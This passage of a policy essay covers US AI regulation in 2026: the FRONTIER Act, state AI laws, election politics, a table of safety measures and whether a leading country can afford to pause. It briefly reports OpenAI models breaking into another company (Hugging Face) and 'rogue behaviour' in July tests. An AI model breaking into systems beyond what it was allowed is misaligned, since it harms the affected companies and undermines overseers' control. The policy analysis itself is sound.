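Anyone can check in February whether the companies met these deadlines, so they are more than rhetoric, but missing them would break no law. In June, by contrast, the government used its legal powers to suspend two Anthropic models. It imposed no similar public ban on OpenAI after models had actually broken into another company. One reason may be that officials have a legal tool for stopping a product but nothing comparable for a test.

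It may take a worse accident to change the law. The United States strengthened its drug laws in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. A Senate drug bill had been struggling for months before the scandal, and Congress passed a stronger version within weeks. The Hugging Face break-in had no such visible victims, but lawmakers could respond just as quickly to an AI disaster because they have bills ready. Counting on such a warning is unwise, though, because the first accident bad enough to change policy could be too bad to recover from.

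### Elections and Congress

Voters can make it less risky for politicians to restrain AI developers, or riskier to be lenient with them. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats won back Congress in the November midterms and will control it from January 2027. KJZZ also notes that voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres.

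Opposition to data centres could slow AI more directly than a safety law, because it can stop companies from building the facilities they need to train models. Residents mostly object to problems such as noise and pollution, and may not care about AGI at all. Trump told communities to make the companies pay and not to "shut them off", and threatened to penalise companies that build abroad instead.

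The election doesn't settle what Congress will do. Democrats want more regulation but have no agreed plan, and they haven't decided whether a federal law should override state laws. The technology industry also has influence on the other side. Technology companies and executives gave over $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign effort and MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports him, according to Outlook Business.

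The FRONTIER Act is one of the more developed proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. It would cover only developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The original text would also have stopped states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, without the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the new version would set a federal "floor", so states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Illinois's law on auditing AI developers, the kind of rule that the original text threatened, would survive wherever it is stricter than the federal act.

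US states are already passing AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In 2026 Connecticut's governor, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law that the group had asked him to veto. The group claims that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue, but this estimate depends on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

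The revision makes the FRONTIER Act more attractive to Democrats but less so to companies and the White House, which want one national standard. The bill also has little time left. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Any law would also need either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a veto threat favours light regulation, because Trump's administration prefers it. An override takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so supporters of a strict bill would need many Republicans. Trump would find it harder to veto a bill that only made the Accord's audits compulsory, since he signed the Accord and its signatories accepted that it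 might later become law.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, want to go much further than audits. They want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt all frontier development. Some Republicans have also backed proposals to slow AI down, but these are much harder to get through Congress than audits.

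### Safety rules and limits on speed

A rule can make AI safer while barely slowing the companies down, but many participants in the American debate treat any regulation as a decision to let China win.

| Measure | What it would do | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Let each government warn the other | None |
| White House Accord | Have companies add controls and hire auditors, voluntarily | Very small |
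| FRONTIER Act | Set national rules for the largest developers, with stricter state rules allowed | Probably small |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Make developers able to shut models down quickly | Small unless someone uses the switch |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until rules exist | Stops the race for a time, and permanently short of superintelligence |
| Irreplaceable's freeze | Halt frontier development | Stops the race |

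Some safety rules could even help a country in the race. Better cybersecurity protects the leader's advantage by making models harder for rivals to steal. Incident reports let one company avoid another's mistakes. A government that wants to stay ahead of China has little reason to oppose rules like these.

A test limits a developer's speed if the developer has to wait for the result. Suppose a company does four major training runs a year and an inspector holds up each one for two weeks. The company loses eight weeks a year, or about 15% of its time, if its other research stops too, and much less if researchers can do other work while they wait. If the inspector can refuse permission, the delay has no upper limit. Companies and regulators can therefore agree that models need testing and still disagree about what should happen when a model fails.

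This is also why rules that don't limit speed can't prevent every accident. An audit may reveal that nobody knows how to control a new model. If the law then lets the company continue, the public learns of the danger, but an accident can be prevented only if somebody is willing to stop.

### Can a leading state spend part of its lead?

Supporters of pacing argue that the leading country can pause for a while without losing its lead. If American companies are about seven months ahead of China and pause for three, they will still be four months ahead when they resume, provided China keeps its usual pace.

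A permanent slowdown is different because it uses up more of the lead every year. At eight weeks a year, as in the testing example, a seven-month lead would last a little under four years. It might last longer because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to imitate. A country that gives up its lead gradually therefore needs to use the time to negotiate an agreement or find safety methods that take less time.

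The lead is worth most if AI is about to speed up AI research. If research became ten times faster, a seven-month lead would be worth 70 months of ordinary progress. A three-month pause just before the speed-up would reduce that to 40 months. That is a large sacrifice, but the leader would still be ahead by more than three years of ordinary progress, and safety work is probably most urgent in the months before such a speed-up.

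The claim's main weakness is that no single company owns the country's lead. A company that pauses alone falls behind its American competitors long before China catches up. The country can use its lead to pause only if all the leading companies pause together, and the government would have to require that or at least allow them to arrange it.

Officials also don't know exactly how much of the American lead they can give up. Public comparisons cover only released models, and a secret Chinese project could make the true lead smaller. A cautious government would keep a margin and avoid a pause of six or seven months, but the uncertainty is a much weaker objection to short pauses. If OpenAI had stopped its July tests for a week when it first noticed rogue behaviour, and every other American developer had also stopped, the country would have given up about 3% of a seven-month lead.
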